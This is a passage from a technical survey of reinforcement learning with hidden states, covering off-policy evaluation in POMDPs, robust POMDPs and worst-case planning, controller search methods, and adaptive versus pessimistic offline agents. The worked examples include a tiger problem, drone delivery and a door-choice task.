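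Belief coverage concerns the past. It requires that the evaluated policy's average belief be a weighted combination, without large weights, of the beliefs produced by the logger's histories. If every history reveals the hidden state, the condition reduces to the ordinary coverage coefficient over hidden states. In the listening example, listening does not move the tiger, so the coefficient is 1, the same as if the two policies were identical.

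Under these conditions, the error after $n$ episodes is at most of order

$$H^2(C_{\text{outcome}}+1)\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{belief}}\,C_{\text{action}}\log(|\mathcal V||\Xi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal V$ and $\Xi$ are the sets of candidate functions, which must satisfy counterparts of realizability and Bellman completeness. The largest one-step action ratio, $C_{\text{action}}$, appears only once instead of once per step. In the listening example it contributes a factor of 2 under the square root, where the full history ratio would contribute a million.

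### Policies that use memory

This result covers evaluated policies without memory. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) show that policies with memory are a problem for any model-free method, meaning one that looks up the policy's actions only at histories in the log. In their example, the logger chooses between L and R by coin toss, and only the last action matters, earning 1 for L and 0 for R. Two evaluated policies act identically after any history that contains an R. If all earlier actions were L, both choose L until the last step, where one chooses L and the other R, so their values are 1 and 0. A model-free method can distinguish them only if the log contains the all-L history, which takes on the order of $2^H$ episodes.

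The difficulty does not come from learning the environment, which the analyst may know completely. Simulating both policies in a correct model gives their values immediately. Zhang and Jiang therefore fit a POMDP by maximum likelihood and evaluate the policy inside it. If each observation carries enough information about the hidden state, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the episode length and the coverage coefficients. The same holds if only the future as a whole carries that information, provided the logging policy is memoryless.

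The fitted models must also satisfy the information condition, and models with too many hidden states may not. Suppose that in the true process the last action alone decides the reward, which is 1 for L and 0 for R, and that two candidate models have hidden states that store the entire action sequence. One model matches the true process. The other differs only in giving R a reward of 1 if every earlier action was also R. Both fit the log equally well until it contains an all-R episode, but they predict rewards of 0 and 1, respectively, for the policy that always chooses R. Storing the full history in a model's hidden state therefore brings back the data requirement of using the full history as the state.

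### Exponential cost when the logger has memory

Zhang and Jiang left open the case in which the logger uses history and only the future as a whole reveals the hidden state, but they conjectured that it was intractable. Luo, Zhou and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Revealing After Overwriting* (October 2026). The table shows which methods can work with a polynomial amount of data under the coverage conditions.

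| Logging policy | Evaluated policy | Each observation is informative | Only the whole future is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No memory | Model-free and model-based | Model-free and model-based |
| No memory | Uses history | Model-based only | Model-based only |
| Uses history | Uses history | Model-based only | None |

The proof constructs two models that share almost everything. Each has a hidden bit, two "preserve" actions and two "reset" actions. In the first step, a preserve action creates the bit, and the probability that it is 1 depends on the model:

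| | First preserve action | Second preserve action |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Later preserve actions keep the bit and produce a blank observation. A reset replaces the bit with a new one, which is 1 with probability 0.1 after one reset action and 0.9 after the other. The next observation shows the new bit with 90% accuracy. The reward at the end equals the bit. The evaluated policy chooses between the two preserve actions with equal probability and never resets, so its value is 0.25 in model 0 and 0.75 in model 1.

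The logger preserves with probability ¼ at each step. After the first reset, the two models behave identically, so an episode helps distinguish them only if the logger never resets. This happens with probability $4^{-(H-1)}$, or about one in a million for $H=11$. With 200,000 or fewer episodes of that length, every estimator has at least a 3/8 chance of being wrong by more than 1/8 in at least one of the two models.

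The usual conditions still hold because the logger has memory. This memory stores which of the two reset actions the logger took last or, if it has not yet reset, which version of the first action it took. The memory is correlated with the hidden bit and influences the choice of the next reset, which affects later observations. On average, the future therefore carries information about the current bit, even though a reset destroys that bit. The coefficients for action, history and outcome coverage stay below 8.1, 113 and 245, respectively, for every episode length.

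That average is misleading once the analyst conditions on a particular history, because the history determines the logger's memory. In a three-step version of model 0, the probability that the final bit is 1 after the first preserve action is 0.300. The formula for loggers without memory gives 0.388 because it averages over memories that this history rules out.

Pessimism cannot make up for having too few episodes, because a method whose lower bound is reliable in model 0 will then usually report at most 0.25 in model 1 as well, where the true value is 0.75. The result does not contradict the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, because their bound also becomes exponential here. Before a reset, the only way to test the hidden bit is to preserve it until the end, which the logger very rarely does.

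Luo and colleagues show that the amount of data needed is not exponential if some functions of the log average to the target values after every individual history, not just across histories, and their squares have a moderate average. Another option is to collect better data, such as a sensor reading taken before a reset, which records evidence that the reset would destroy. If the sensor has an unknown bias, readings before the reset alone still require exponentially many episodes, because the analyst cannot separate the bias from the bit's true probability. Readings after a reset can calibrate the sensor, since the distribution of the new bit is known. With a fixed average budget per episode for each kind of reading, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on $H$.

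### When recent history is enough

Many analysts avoid core tests and hidden-state models by keeping only the last few steps. A statistical test can help to choose the number of steps, as in the diabetes study, but it does not limit the error that remains. Filter stability does. It requires any two beliefs about the hidden state to move closer together after the same action and observation:

$$\lVert b^{h,a,o}-b^{h',a,o}\rVert_{\text{TV}}\le(1-\kappa)\,\lVert b^{h}-b^{h'}\rVert_{\text{TV}},\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

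Old information then loses its influence at a geometric rate. This tends to happen when the hidden state changes quickly relative to how much the observations reveal. The tiger problem fails the condition because the tiger never moves. If two listeners put the probability of "left" at 0.1 and 0.3, a sound from the left would move their estimates further apart, to about 0.21 and 0.5.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, analyse agents that maximise reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. They treat the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state. Under filter stability, the reward and cost of any policy in this model differ from the true ones by at most

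$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor again. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 200 for $l=0$ and first drops below 10, the largest possible return, at $l=5$. Getting it below 0.1 takes $l=11$. For a fixed $l$, the guarantee has an error floor that more data cannot lower.

The method was tested on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and several unsafe squares. The agent saw one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near hazard". The label was usually correct, but many squares shared the same one. The agent chose among four moves, earned 1 for each step at the goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on an unsafe square. The discounted cost was supposed to stay below 0.692. The policies were trained for 10,000 rounds using exact calculations in the shortened-history model, so the training had no sampling error.

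| Past steps kept ($l$) | Possible full-length windows | Average reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

A near-optimal policy that tracks the full belief earns a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. The policy that uses four past steps earns about 0.10 less, but it exceeds the cost limit by about a third. Without a cost limit, a belief-based policy earns 3.898 at a cost of 1.302. Choosing at random between the two belief-based policies, so that the average cost matches that of the four-step policy, would earn about 3.61. At equal cost, the four-step policy therefore falls short by about 0.28.

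Part of the excess cost may come from stopping training after 10,000 rounds. The rest shows how a policy can meet a cost limit in a model with merged histories but exceed it in reality. Zaccaria and colleagues recommend tightening the limit inside the model by the error bound. In their experiments with three past steps, a tighter limit reduced both the true cost and the reward. Their guarantees apply to the average over all policies produced during training, not to the last one, and their agent can collect new data.

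An offline analyst can use filter stability to restore a valid lower bound. Histories that share the last $l$ steps have next-observation distributions within $(1-\kappa)^l$ of each other in total variation, so adding that amount to the sampling margin of an (s,a)-rectangular set over windows satisfies the covering condition. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $l=4$, the extra margin is 0.0625. A policy that earns 1 at every step is worth 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, but its lower bound could then fall to 6.4 even with unlimited data, if nature can use the margin to end all future rewards. With $l=8$ the bound would be at least 9.6, but a problem the size of the grid would have 160,000 times as many windows to estimate.

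## Robust POMDPs: worst-case planning with hidden states

The methods of the last section use a log to learn how the past affects the future. When an expert can instead list the hidden states but knows the probabilities only roughly, a robust POMDP can model the problem by combining that list with a set of possible probabilities. For example, in a collision-avoidance problem from *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), the designer knows that the pilot may or may not be responsive, but knows only that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8.

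### Known states and uncertain probabilities

Formally, an ambiguity set takes the place of a POMDP's exact transition and observation probabilities, and nature chooses from it. The agent usually sees neither the hidden state nor nature's choice. If $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting on its history and $\theta$ is nature's rule for choosing probabilities, the robust value over $H$ steps is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

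Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that any robust POMDP can be rewritten with all its uncertainty in the transitions. The new hidden state includes the current observation, so each state produces its observation with certainty, and an unreliable sensor becomes an uncertain transition.

An agent in a robust POMDP can't compute its belief exactly, because Bayes' rule needs the probabilities that nature chose and the agent doesn't know them. This difficulty doesn't arise in robust MDPs, where the agent sees the state. Suppose the houseplant's carer knows only that the surface looks dry on 20% to 40% of mornings when the roots are soaked, instead of exactly 30%. A carer who starts with a 0.9 chance of soaked roots and sees a dry surface should lower that chance to between 0.67 and 0.80. If the roots stay as they are and the surface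 looks dry again the next morning, the range becomes 0.31 to 0.64.

### What nature chooses and what the agent learns

In 2015, Takayuki Osogami extended the standard recursion over beliefs to robust POMDPs. For a belief $\mu$, it has the form

$$V(\mu)=\max_a\min_{P}\Big[\sum_s\mu(s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\mu,a,P)\,V(\mu'_{a,o,P})\Big],$$

where $\mu'_{a,o,P}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $o$ if the probabilities are $P$. Nature picks $P$ after the agent has acted and may pick a different one at the next step. The planner updates the belief as if nature had made the worst choice, so the tracked belief may differ from the true chance of each hidden state. The recursion also has to cover a continuum of beliefs, which limits it to small problems.

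Soroush Saghafian's 2018 version assumes a single fixed but unknown model and does not assume that nature is adversarial. Bovy and colleagues point out that Saghafian's algorithm does not match this problem, because it lets nature choose the model again at every step.

In 2021, Hideaki Nakao, Ruiwei Jiang and Siqian Shen proposed a model that gives the agent more information. Nature chooses a distribution over the possible probabilities, within limits on moments such as the mean. It again moves after the agent and can choose again at each step. At the end of the step, the agent receives side information about the probabilities that applied and uses it to update its belief. A carer who learned each evening that that day's figure had been 20% would arrive at 0.67 instead of a range.

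### Fixed choices and fresh choices

These models differ in whether nature chooses once or again at every step. Grand-Clément shows that this difference does not affect the value of a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, where the best policy needs no memory. Bovy and colleagues prove that it can affect the value when states are hidden.

In their example, an episode begins with a signal that both the agent and nature see, which is light or dark with equal probability. After a dark signal, the process is always in hidden state Q. After a light signal, it is in hidden state P with probability 0.9 and in Q with probability 0.1. The process then makes a random transition, and the agent must choose between actions a and b without seeing the resulting state.

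| Hidden situation | Probability of the outcome | Correct action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $p$ | a | 200 |
| P | $1-p$ | b | 100 |
| Q | $q$ | b | 200 |
| Q | $1-q$ | a | 100 |

The wrong action earns nothing. Nature can set $p$ and $q$ independently, each between 0.1 and 0.9.

After a light signal, the agent does best by choosing $a$ one third of the time. This earns an average of 66⅔ in P, whatever $p$ is, and $33⅓+100q$ in Q. Weighting these averages by 0.9 and 0.1 gives $63⅓+10q$.

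Suppose first that nature can choose $q$ after seeing the signal. It picks 0.1 after a light signal, which leaves the agent with 64⅓. After a dark signal, the agent can choose action $a$ two thirds of the time and earn 66⅔ whatever the value of $q$. The average over the two signals is 65½.

If nature has to fix $q$ before the signal, the agent can do better by choosing action $a$ 70% of the time after a dark signal, which earns $70-10q$. The average of this and the $63⅓+10q$ it earns after the other signal is 66⅔ for every $q$, because a value that hurts the agent after one signal helps it equally after the other. The agent remembers the signal and acts differently in Q depending on it, so nature would do better by varying $q$ with the signal too.

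The difference is small here, but it can make a guarantee false. The policy for a fixed $q$ has a guaranteed value of 66⅔, but it earns only 62⅔ if $q$ is 0.1 after light signals and 0.9 after dark ones. The policy for a changing $q$ earns at least 65½ whether $q$ changes or not.

Bovy and colleagues use the term stickiness for the rule that determines when nature's choices become fixed. In a longer version of the example, the value is 74.03 if nature fixes everything at the start and 70.85 if it never has to fix anything. Under an intermediate rule, nature has to fix each probability the first time it might have affected a transition, given the current observation and action, and the value is 71.90.

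### When nature sees the agent's action

The order of play can matter much more, even when nothing is hidden. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, action a earns 300 with probability $p$ and action b earns 300 with probability $1-p$. Nature chooses $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

If nature sees the agent's action first, it sets $p=0.1$ after a and $p=0.9$ after b, so either action is worth 30. If nature must choose $p$ before the agent acts, the agent can toss a coin to decide between a and b and earn 150 whatever $p$ is. Nature can limit the agent to 150 by setting $p=0.5$.

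If nature sees the action, it can use two different values of $p$ where the model has only one, which has the same effect as enlarging the set to an (s,a)-rectangular one. If the set is already (s,a)-rectangular and nature chooses anew at each step, the order of moves doesn't matter, because nature can choose a response to each action in advance. The order can matter under weaker forms of rectangularity. In a third example, nature chooses independently for each action, but its choices are linked across states and fixed once made. The value is 40 if the agent moves first and 51 3/7 if nature does.

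### A dented blade and a changing wind

Bovy and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone to show which assumption suits each kind of uncertainty. The hidden state is the drone's location, the observations are estimates of that location, and the uncertain probabilities are the drone's chances of reaching each neighbouring location.

A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature should choose that probability only once. Wind changes during the flight, and a forecast only narrows the range of drift probabilities, so nature should be free to choose again at each step. The case is intermediate if the municipality is installing monitors to detect drones in no-fly zones. The drone's chance of detection can vary while the municipality tries out different positions, but it is fixed once the positions are final.

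Treating the dent as wind gives a valid bound but wastes information. The dent causes a constant drift, so the first few minutes of the flight help to predict the rest, just as the past revealed which kernel applied in Grand-Clément's example with two kernels. If nature can choose a new drift at every step, as with wind, earlier drift may not help to predict later drift. Treating the wind as a dent is more dangerous, because the resulting policy may rely on gains and losses cancelling out, like the policy that appeared to guarantee 66⅔.

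It is reasonable to let nature move first, because neither the dent nor the wind responds to the drone's latest command. Someone who watches the drone and jams its signals might respond to that command, and letting the agent move first would account for this threat.

### Turning the problem into a game

Bovy and colleagues translate robust POMDPs into partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with opposing interests take turns and may each see only part of the state. The game's state contains the POMDP's hidden state and any choices nature has already fixed. Each pair of policies in the robust POMDP corresponds to a pair of policies in the game that has the same value.

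The two assumptions about nature also give the translated game different numbers of states. If nature always chooses anew, the game has a finite number of states, one for each hidden state and one for each combination of hidden state and action. If nature has to commit at the start, the game has infinitely many states, because each possible commitment leads to a separate continuation.

For problems with a fixed number of steps, Bovy and colleagues use the game to prove that

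$$\max_\pi\min_\theta V^{\pi,\theta}=\min_\theta\max_\pi V^{\pi,\theta}.$$

The highest average return that the agent can guarantee therefore equals the lowest upper limit that nature can impose on it, and some policy achieves this guarantee. In the example with a fixed $q$, nature can set $p=q=⅓$. Both actions then earn an average of 66⅔ after either signal, so no policy can do better. Nature has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so the usual existence theorems don't apply, and the proof uses a theorem about convex games instead. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to discounted problems that never end.

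Two papers from 2026 show that the translation also works in the other direction. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, August 2026) studies goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a bad state forever. It assumes that nature chooses again at each step from an (s,a)-rectangular set with finitely many corners, such as a set of probability intervals.

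Nature's choice of a point in such a set is equivalent to a random choice among its corners. For example, choosing 0.1 three quarters of the time and 0.9 one quarter of the time has the same effect as setting $q=0.3$. Each step of the robust POMDP can therefore become two moves in a game, one by the agent and one by an opponent whose actions are the corners. The reverse conversion replaces each of the opponent's turns with a state where the agent has only a dummy action and the ambiguity set contains all random mixtures of the opponent's options.

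*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, October 2026) extends the equivalence to rewards. Its translation preserves the whole distribution of returns up to a constant factor, not only the average, so the equivalence also covers risk measures such as the average return in the worst 5% of cases.

Known results about games now carry over to robust POMDPs. The table summarises some of them. Its first two rows are based on the August paper and the others on the October paper.

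| Question | Hidden states | Visible states |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid a bad state with probability 1? | Decidable, in exponential time | Decidable, in linear time |
| Can it avoid a bad state with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | In NP and coNP |
| Can its expected discounted reward exceed a given number? | Undecidable, but the best value can be approximated | In NP and coNP |
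| Can its expected long-run average reward exceed a given number? | Undecidable | In NP and coNP |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every problem. In the discounted case, an algorithm can approximate the best worst-case value to any accuracy, but if that value equals the given number exactly, no approximation can settle the question. The problems marked "in NP and coNP" have short proofs for both positive and negative answers. They are at least as hard as simple stochastic games, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

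A planner can therefore determine whether some policy is certain to keep the drone out of the no-fly zones, although this may take exponential time. No general method can determine whether some policy keeps it out with at least 95% probability. If the number of steps is fixed, an algorithm can compare the best expected reward with a threshold, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

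The discounted question is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, where all the probabilities are known, so robustness is not the main cause of this difficulty. Practical planners are therefore designed to find a good policy with a reliable bound, and they usually can't prove that the policy is optimal.

### Evaluating policies with limited memory

A finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes, makes such a bound practical. At each step, the current node and observation determine the probabilities of the actions and the next node. A controller for the light/dark example needs two nodes to remember the signal.

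For a given controller, the planner doesn't need beliefs. It can calculate a worst-case value for each combination of hidden state $s$ and node $n$:

$$L(s,n)=\sum_a\delta(a\mid n,o_s)\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,L(s',n')\Big].$$

Here $o_s$ is the observation that state $s$ produces, $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities, and $n'$ is the next node. With nine nodes and 13,000 hidden states, about the size of the largest problem Galesloot and colleagues consider, there are 117,000 values to calculate.

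This recursion lets nature make a separate choice at each node, although the real probabilities can't depend on the agent's memory. Galesloot and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is valid but may be too cautious. In the light/dark example, the nodes record the signal, so the recursion lets nature choose a different $q$ after each signal. The bound is 62⅔ for the policy designed for a fixed $q$ and 65½ for the other policy. This method therefore can't confirm the guarantee of 66⅔, even if $q$ is fixed.

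### Searching for a robust controller

Evaluating a controller is much easier than finding a good one. In 2021, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues used sequential convex programming (SCP) to search for one. SCP improves a controller by solving a series of simpler optimisation problems. The analyst must choose the number of nodes and the structure of the memory in advance, and each additional node adds variables to the problem.

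Galesloot and colleagues instead propose pessimistic iterative planning, which alternates between computing a controller and finding a POMDP on which that controller performs badly. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, starts with any POMDP in the ambiguity set and quickly computes an approximate policy for it. It then simulates this policy and trains a recurrent network to imitate the policy's actions from the history alone. A clustering algorithm groups the network's memory vectors, and each group becomes a node of a finite-state controller.

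The recursion gives the controller's exact worst-case bound. A linear program then looks for a single POMDP in the set that is as bad as possible for the controller, this time with the same probabilities at every node. The next round starts from this POMDP.

Such alternation can cycle. In the earlier example, the best response to $q=0.1$ after a dark signal is to always choose a, which earns an average of 90. Nature can then switch to $q=0.9$, which cuts the average to 10. The agent's best response is now to always choose b, and nature can switch back to $q=0.1$. Both policies have a lower worst-case average than the mixture that earns 66⅔ for every $q$.

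Galesloot and colleagues say their scheme converges to a local optimum if each controller improves on the last and each new POMDP is the worst one. Training a network can't guarantee the first condition, so they keep training the same network from round to round and save the best controller found so far. A failed round can waste time, but the saved controller's bound still holds.

They tested rFSCNet on the collision-avoidance problem, Aircraft, and three grid worlds with moving adversaries: Avoid, Evade and Intercept. In the grid worlds, the probability that a move would carry the agent several squares instead of one was uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows worst-case expected costs for two of the problems, so lower is better.

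| Method | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| rFSCNet, median of 20 runs | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| rFSCNet, best of 20 runs | 102.03 | 36.65 |
| SCP with 3 nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| SCP with 9 nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| Best possible if the agent could see the state | 94.24 | 31.19 |

The last row is a lower bound on the cost of any policy that can't see the state. On Aircraft, the median rFSCNet controller is about 10% above this bound, compared with 23% for the better SCP controller. On Evade, the two methods are nearly equal, at about 21% and 22%. It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap a better planner could close, because some of it is unavoidable when the state is hidden.

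SCP did worse with nine nodes than with three, even though a controller can ignore nodes it doesn't need, possibly because the larger search has more poor local optima. It did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems with nine nodes, but with three it had the best result on Intercept, where the agent has to gather information. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that rFSCNet did worse there because its approximate policies are computed as if the agent will see the state after one step, and so give no value to gathering information first.

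They also tested whether the search for bad POMDPs was worthwhile by training the same kind of network on one fixed POMDP or on a random one in each round. On Aircraft and Intercept, rFSCNet's median result was better than at least three quarters of the runs with each alternative. On Evade, some alternatives did as well or better. On Avoid, training on the upper ends of the intervals gave slightly better results than rFSCNet, but the other alternatives did very badly. An analyst who guesses the worst probabilities can therefore skip the search, but can't know in advance that the guess is right.

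In 2025, Galesloot and different co-authors studied hidden-model POMDPs, where the ambiguity set is a finite collection of POMDPs that have the same actions and observations and include the true model. A verification method finds the worst model for the current controller, and policy gradients then adjust the controller in small steps to improve its value in that model. With small steps, the controller is less likely to jump between extremes than with complete best responses. The method can handle collections of more than 100,000 models.

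### Aliasing inside and outside the list

A robust POMDP can handle exact aliasing if its state space includes the aliased states separately. In the left/right example, situations A and B both look like x. Suppose an expert lists them as separate states and specifies that A gives a reward with probability at most 0.1 and B with probability at least 0.9. The worst case is then 0.5 for going left and 0.9 for going right, so the planner makes the correct choice with a valid bound. It can distinguish A from B even though they look identical, because the model specifies which action leads to which situation.

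The list itself may be too coarse. Suppose Q in the light/dark example is really two situations, one that follows light signals and has $q=0.1$, and one that follows dark signals and has $q=0.9$. Both values lie within the expert's range, but no single $q$ describes both situations, so a planner who assumes $q$ is fixed will promise 66⅔ and get 62⅔.

The bound of 65½ still holds, because it allows $q$ to change. In general, the recursion for $L(s,n)$ gives a valid lower bound if the ambiguity set meets the covering condition for the listed hidden states, with any unlisted factors counted as part of the past.

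This kind of protection can greatly lower the guarantee. If the expert had listed the two versions of Q separately, with their correct values, the agent could always choose b after a dark signal and earn 180 there, which would raise the guarantee from 65½ to about 122. A wide range of probabilities can keep the bound true when the model lacks a feature, but the agent still can't use that feature when it plans.

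The range also has to be wide enough. If the missing feature lowered $q$ to 0 after light signals, outside the permitted range, the policy with a guarantee of 65½ would earn only 65. To rule this out, the expert has to know how strongly unlisted features can affect the probabilities, which is hard to judge for a feature nobody has thought of. Hidden-model POMDPs partly help, because the collection can include models with different lists of hidden states. A planner who is unsure whether Q is one situation or two can include both possibilities, but the guarantee still requires the true model to be in the collection.

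## Agents that are pessimistic over models of whole histories

An agent that doesn't know which of several models it faces has a hidden state, even if every model is an ordinary MDP whose state the agent sees. The past is useful because it helps reveal which model applies, as in Grand-Clément's example with two kernels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) call this problem an epistemic POMDP in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, because the hidden part comes from the agent's incomplete knowledge of the world rather than from the limits of its sensors.

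### Not knowing which MDP it is

Let $P(M\mid D)$ be the probability of MDP $M$ given the training data $D$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one MDP from this distribution and keeps it until the end. The agent sees the state $s$, but the full hidden state is the pair $(M,s)$. If the true MDP is itself a draw from the agent's prior, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real world is

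$$J(\pi)=\sum_M P(M\mid D)\,J_M(\pi),$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in $M$. This is also its return in the epistemic POMDP, so the best policy for one is the best for the other.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which door is unlocked, so the state is fully visible, but the agent has to interpret a picture that was not in its training data. Suppose the agent gives one door a probability of 0.7 of being unlocked and the others 0.1 each.

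| Policy | Average number of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Always try the likeliest door | No limit: the agent never gets out in 30% of episodes |
| Best policy without memory | 2.19 |
| Try the doors in order of likelihood | 0.6 |

The best memoryless policy picks doors at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.1. It tries the most likely door 47% of the time and often retries doors that have already failed.

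Memory also helps a pessimistic agent that minimises the average number of failed attempts under the least favourable door. Without memory, the agent does best by picking each of the four doors with equal probability at every attempt, which gives an average of three failed attempts. With memory, it can try the doors in random order without repeating any, which lowers the average to 1.5.

The gap can become arbitrarily large. In another example from the 2022 study, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with $n$ squares on each side and loses 1 per step. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and the logged data include no visits to either end. An adaptive agent walks to one end and turns round if it finds no exit, for an average return of $-2n$. No memoryless policy averages more than $-n^2/2$, because a policy that reaches one end quickly is slow to come back. With $n=10$,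 the adaptive agent needs 20 steps on average, while an agent that chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin on every square needs 300.

As in other POMDPs, a belief can replace the full history. Here the belief consists of the current state and the updated probabilities of the candidate MDPs.

### Adaptive policies on offline benchmarks

The 2022 method, APE-V, trains several value functions on the log and one policy that takes a weight for each of them as extra input. Training uses many random weightings, so the policy learns how to act under each. At deployment, the weights start equal. After each step, value functions that predicted the outcome badly lose weight, and the policy relies more on the rest.

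The table compares APE-V with pessimistic methods that use the same kind of ensemble. The maze rows show the share of new mazes solved, and the others show normalised returns on D4RL robot tasks. All values are averages over four runs.

| Task | Pessimistic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, trained on 200 | 23% | 31% |
| Mazes, trained on 1,000 | 75% | 79% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 67.5 | 69.1 |
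| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.8 | 98.5 |
| Walker, medium | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 78.7 | 82.9 |

The gain is clearest on mazes with little training data. With 1,000 training mazes, the difference is no larger than the reported margins of error. A method that ignored uncertainty solved 24% and 75% of the mazes, so pessimism brought no benefit there. Ghosh and colleagues call the D4RL gains relatively minor and suggest that those datasets are rarely consistent with several distinct explanations.

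In the tested version of the door problem, which used photographs as the pictures, the pessimistic agent sometimes didn't try any door. One value function assigned a high value to going right and a low value to going up, and another did the reverse. Both assigned an acceptable value to staying put, so a penalty for disagreement gave it the highest score.

### Average returns and worst cases

An adaptive policy that maximises the average differs from a pessimistic policy with memory, as another of their examples shows. In it, a log covers a city's main roads well and its side streets hardly at all. The main road takes 30 minutes. A side street has a 0.7 probability of being clear, in which case it takes 20 minutes. If it is blocked, a driver who persists needs 90 minutes, and one who turns back needs 40 in total.

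| Policy | Average time | Worst time |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 | 30 |
| Side street, never turning back | 41 | 90 |
| Side street, turning back if blocked | 26 | 40 |

Without memory, the main road is best both on average and in the worst case. Memory makes trying the side street better on average, but the main road is still best in the worst case. The argument for adapting also depends on being able to turn back.

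*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalties. Its agent, NEUBAY, bases its actions on its history and maximises average return over a distribution of learned world models. Without penalties, value estimates tend to become too high, but simulating several hundred steps at a time limited this overestimation. NEUBAY was competitive with leading conservative methods on two offline benchmark suites and beat the previous best results on seven datasets.

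Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend this into a general argument in a later position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should leave it able to remember, explore and correct itself. If training gives an action a probability near zero, the policy may never return to it, even if a single trial would show that it is good. They propose to score a policy on its total return over several episodes, so that what it learns in the first episode can raise its score by improving the later ones.

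They also give reasons for conservatism. Value estimates for actions missing from the log are unreliable, and staying close to the log is safer when the stakes are high. They accept that some conservatism may be necessary, and they describe guarantees for policies that discover good unlogged actions as largely an open problem. Their argument for relying on an average over plausible models is persuasive for a robot that can try again, but much weaker for the sepsis patients discussed earlier, because a high average does not guarantee any minimum outcome for an individual patient.

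### Pessimism without states

An agent can plan for the worst case without relying on states. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), each world-model $\nu$ predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history and the latest action. The agent starts with a weight $w(\nu)$ on every model in a countable class and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

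The left/right example shows how this approach handles aliasing. If the agent went right in eight episodes and was rewarded at x each time, and went left in two and was not rewarded, a model in which x always gives a reward with probability 0.8 assigns these outcomes a probability of $0.8^8\times0.2^2$, or 0.0067. A model in which x gives a reward only after the agent goes right assigns them a probability of 1. The second model's weight relative to the first therefore grows by a factor of about 149, without anyone having to decide whether x is a state.

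At each step the agent takes the models with the highest weights until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and $\beta=0.95$, it keeps the first three. It then follows the plan

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the plan's discounted value after history $h$ according to $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

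If the true model $\mu$ is in the set, the lowest value is a lower bound on what the plan would earn. The weight of $\mu$ can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. So $\mu$ stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-(1-\beta)/w(\mu)$. With a starting weight of 0.01 and $\beta=0.9999$, that probability is at least 99%. The lower bound on earnings applies to a plan that the agent carries through, but this agent chooses a new set and a new plan after every observation.

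### When the agent asks for help

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give theirs a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent doesn't know how the mentor chooses actions, but it learns from the mentor's past actions. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor act. For example, if the two values are 0.7 and 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it lets the mentor act with probability 0.1. It also lets the mentor act whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

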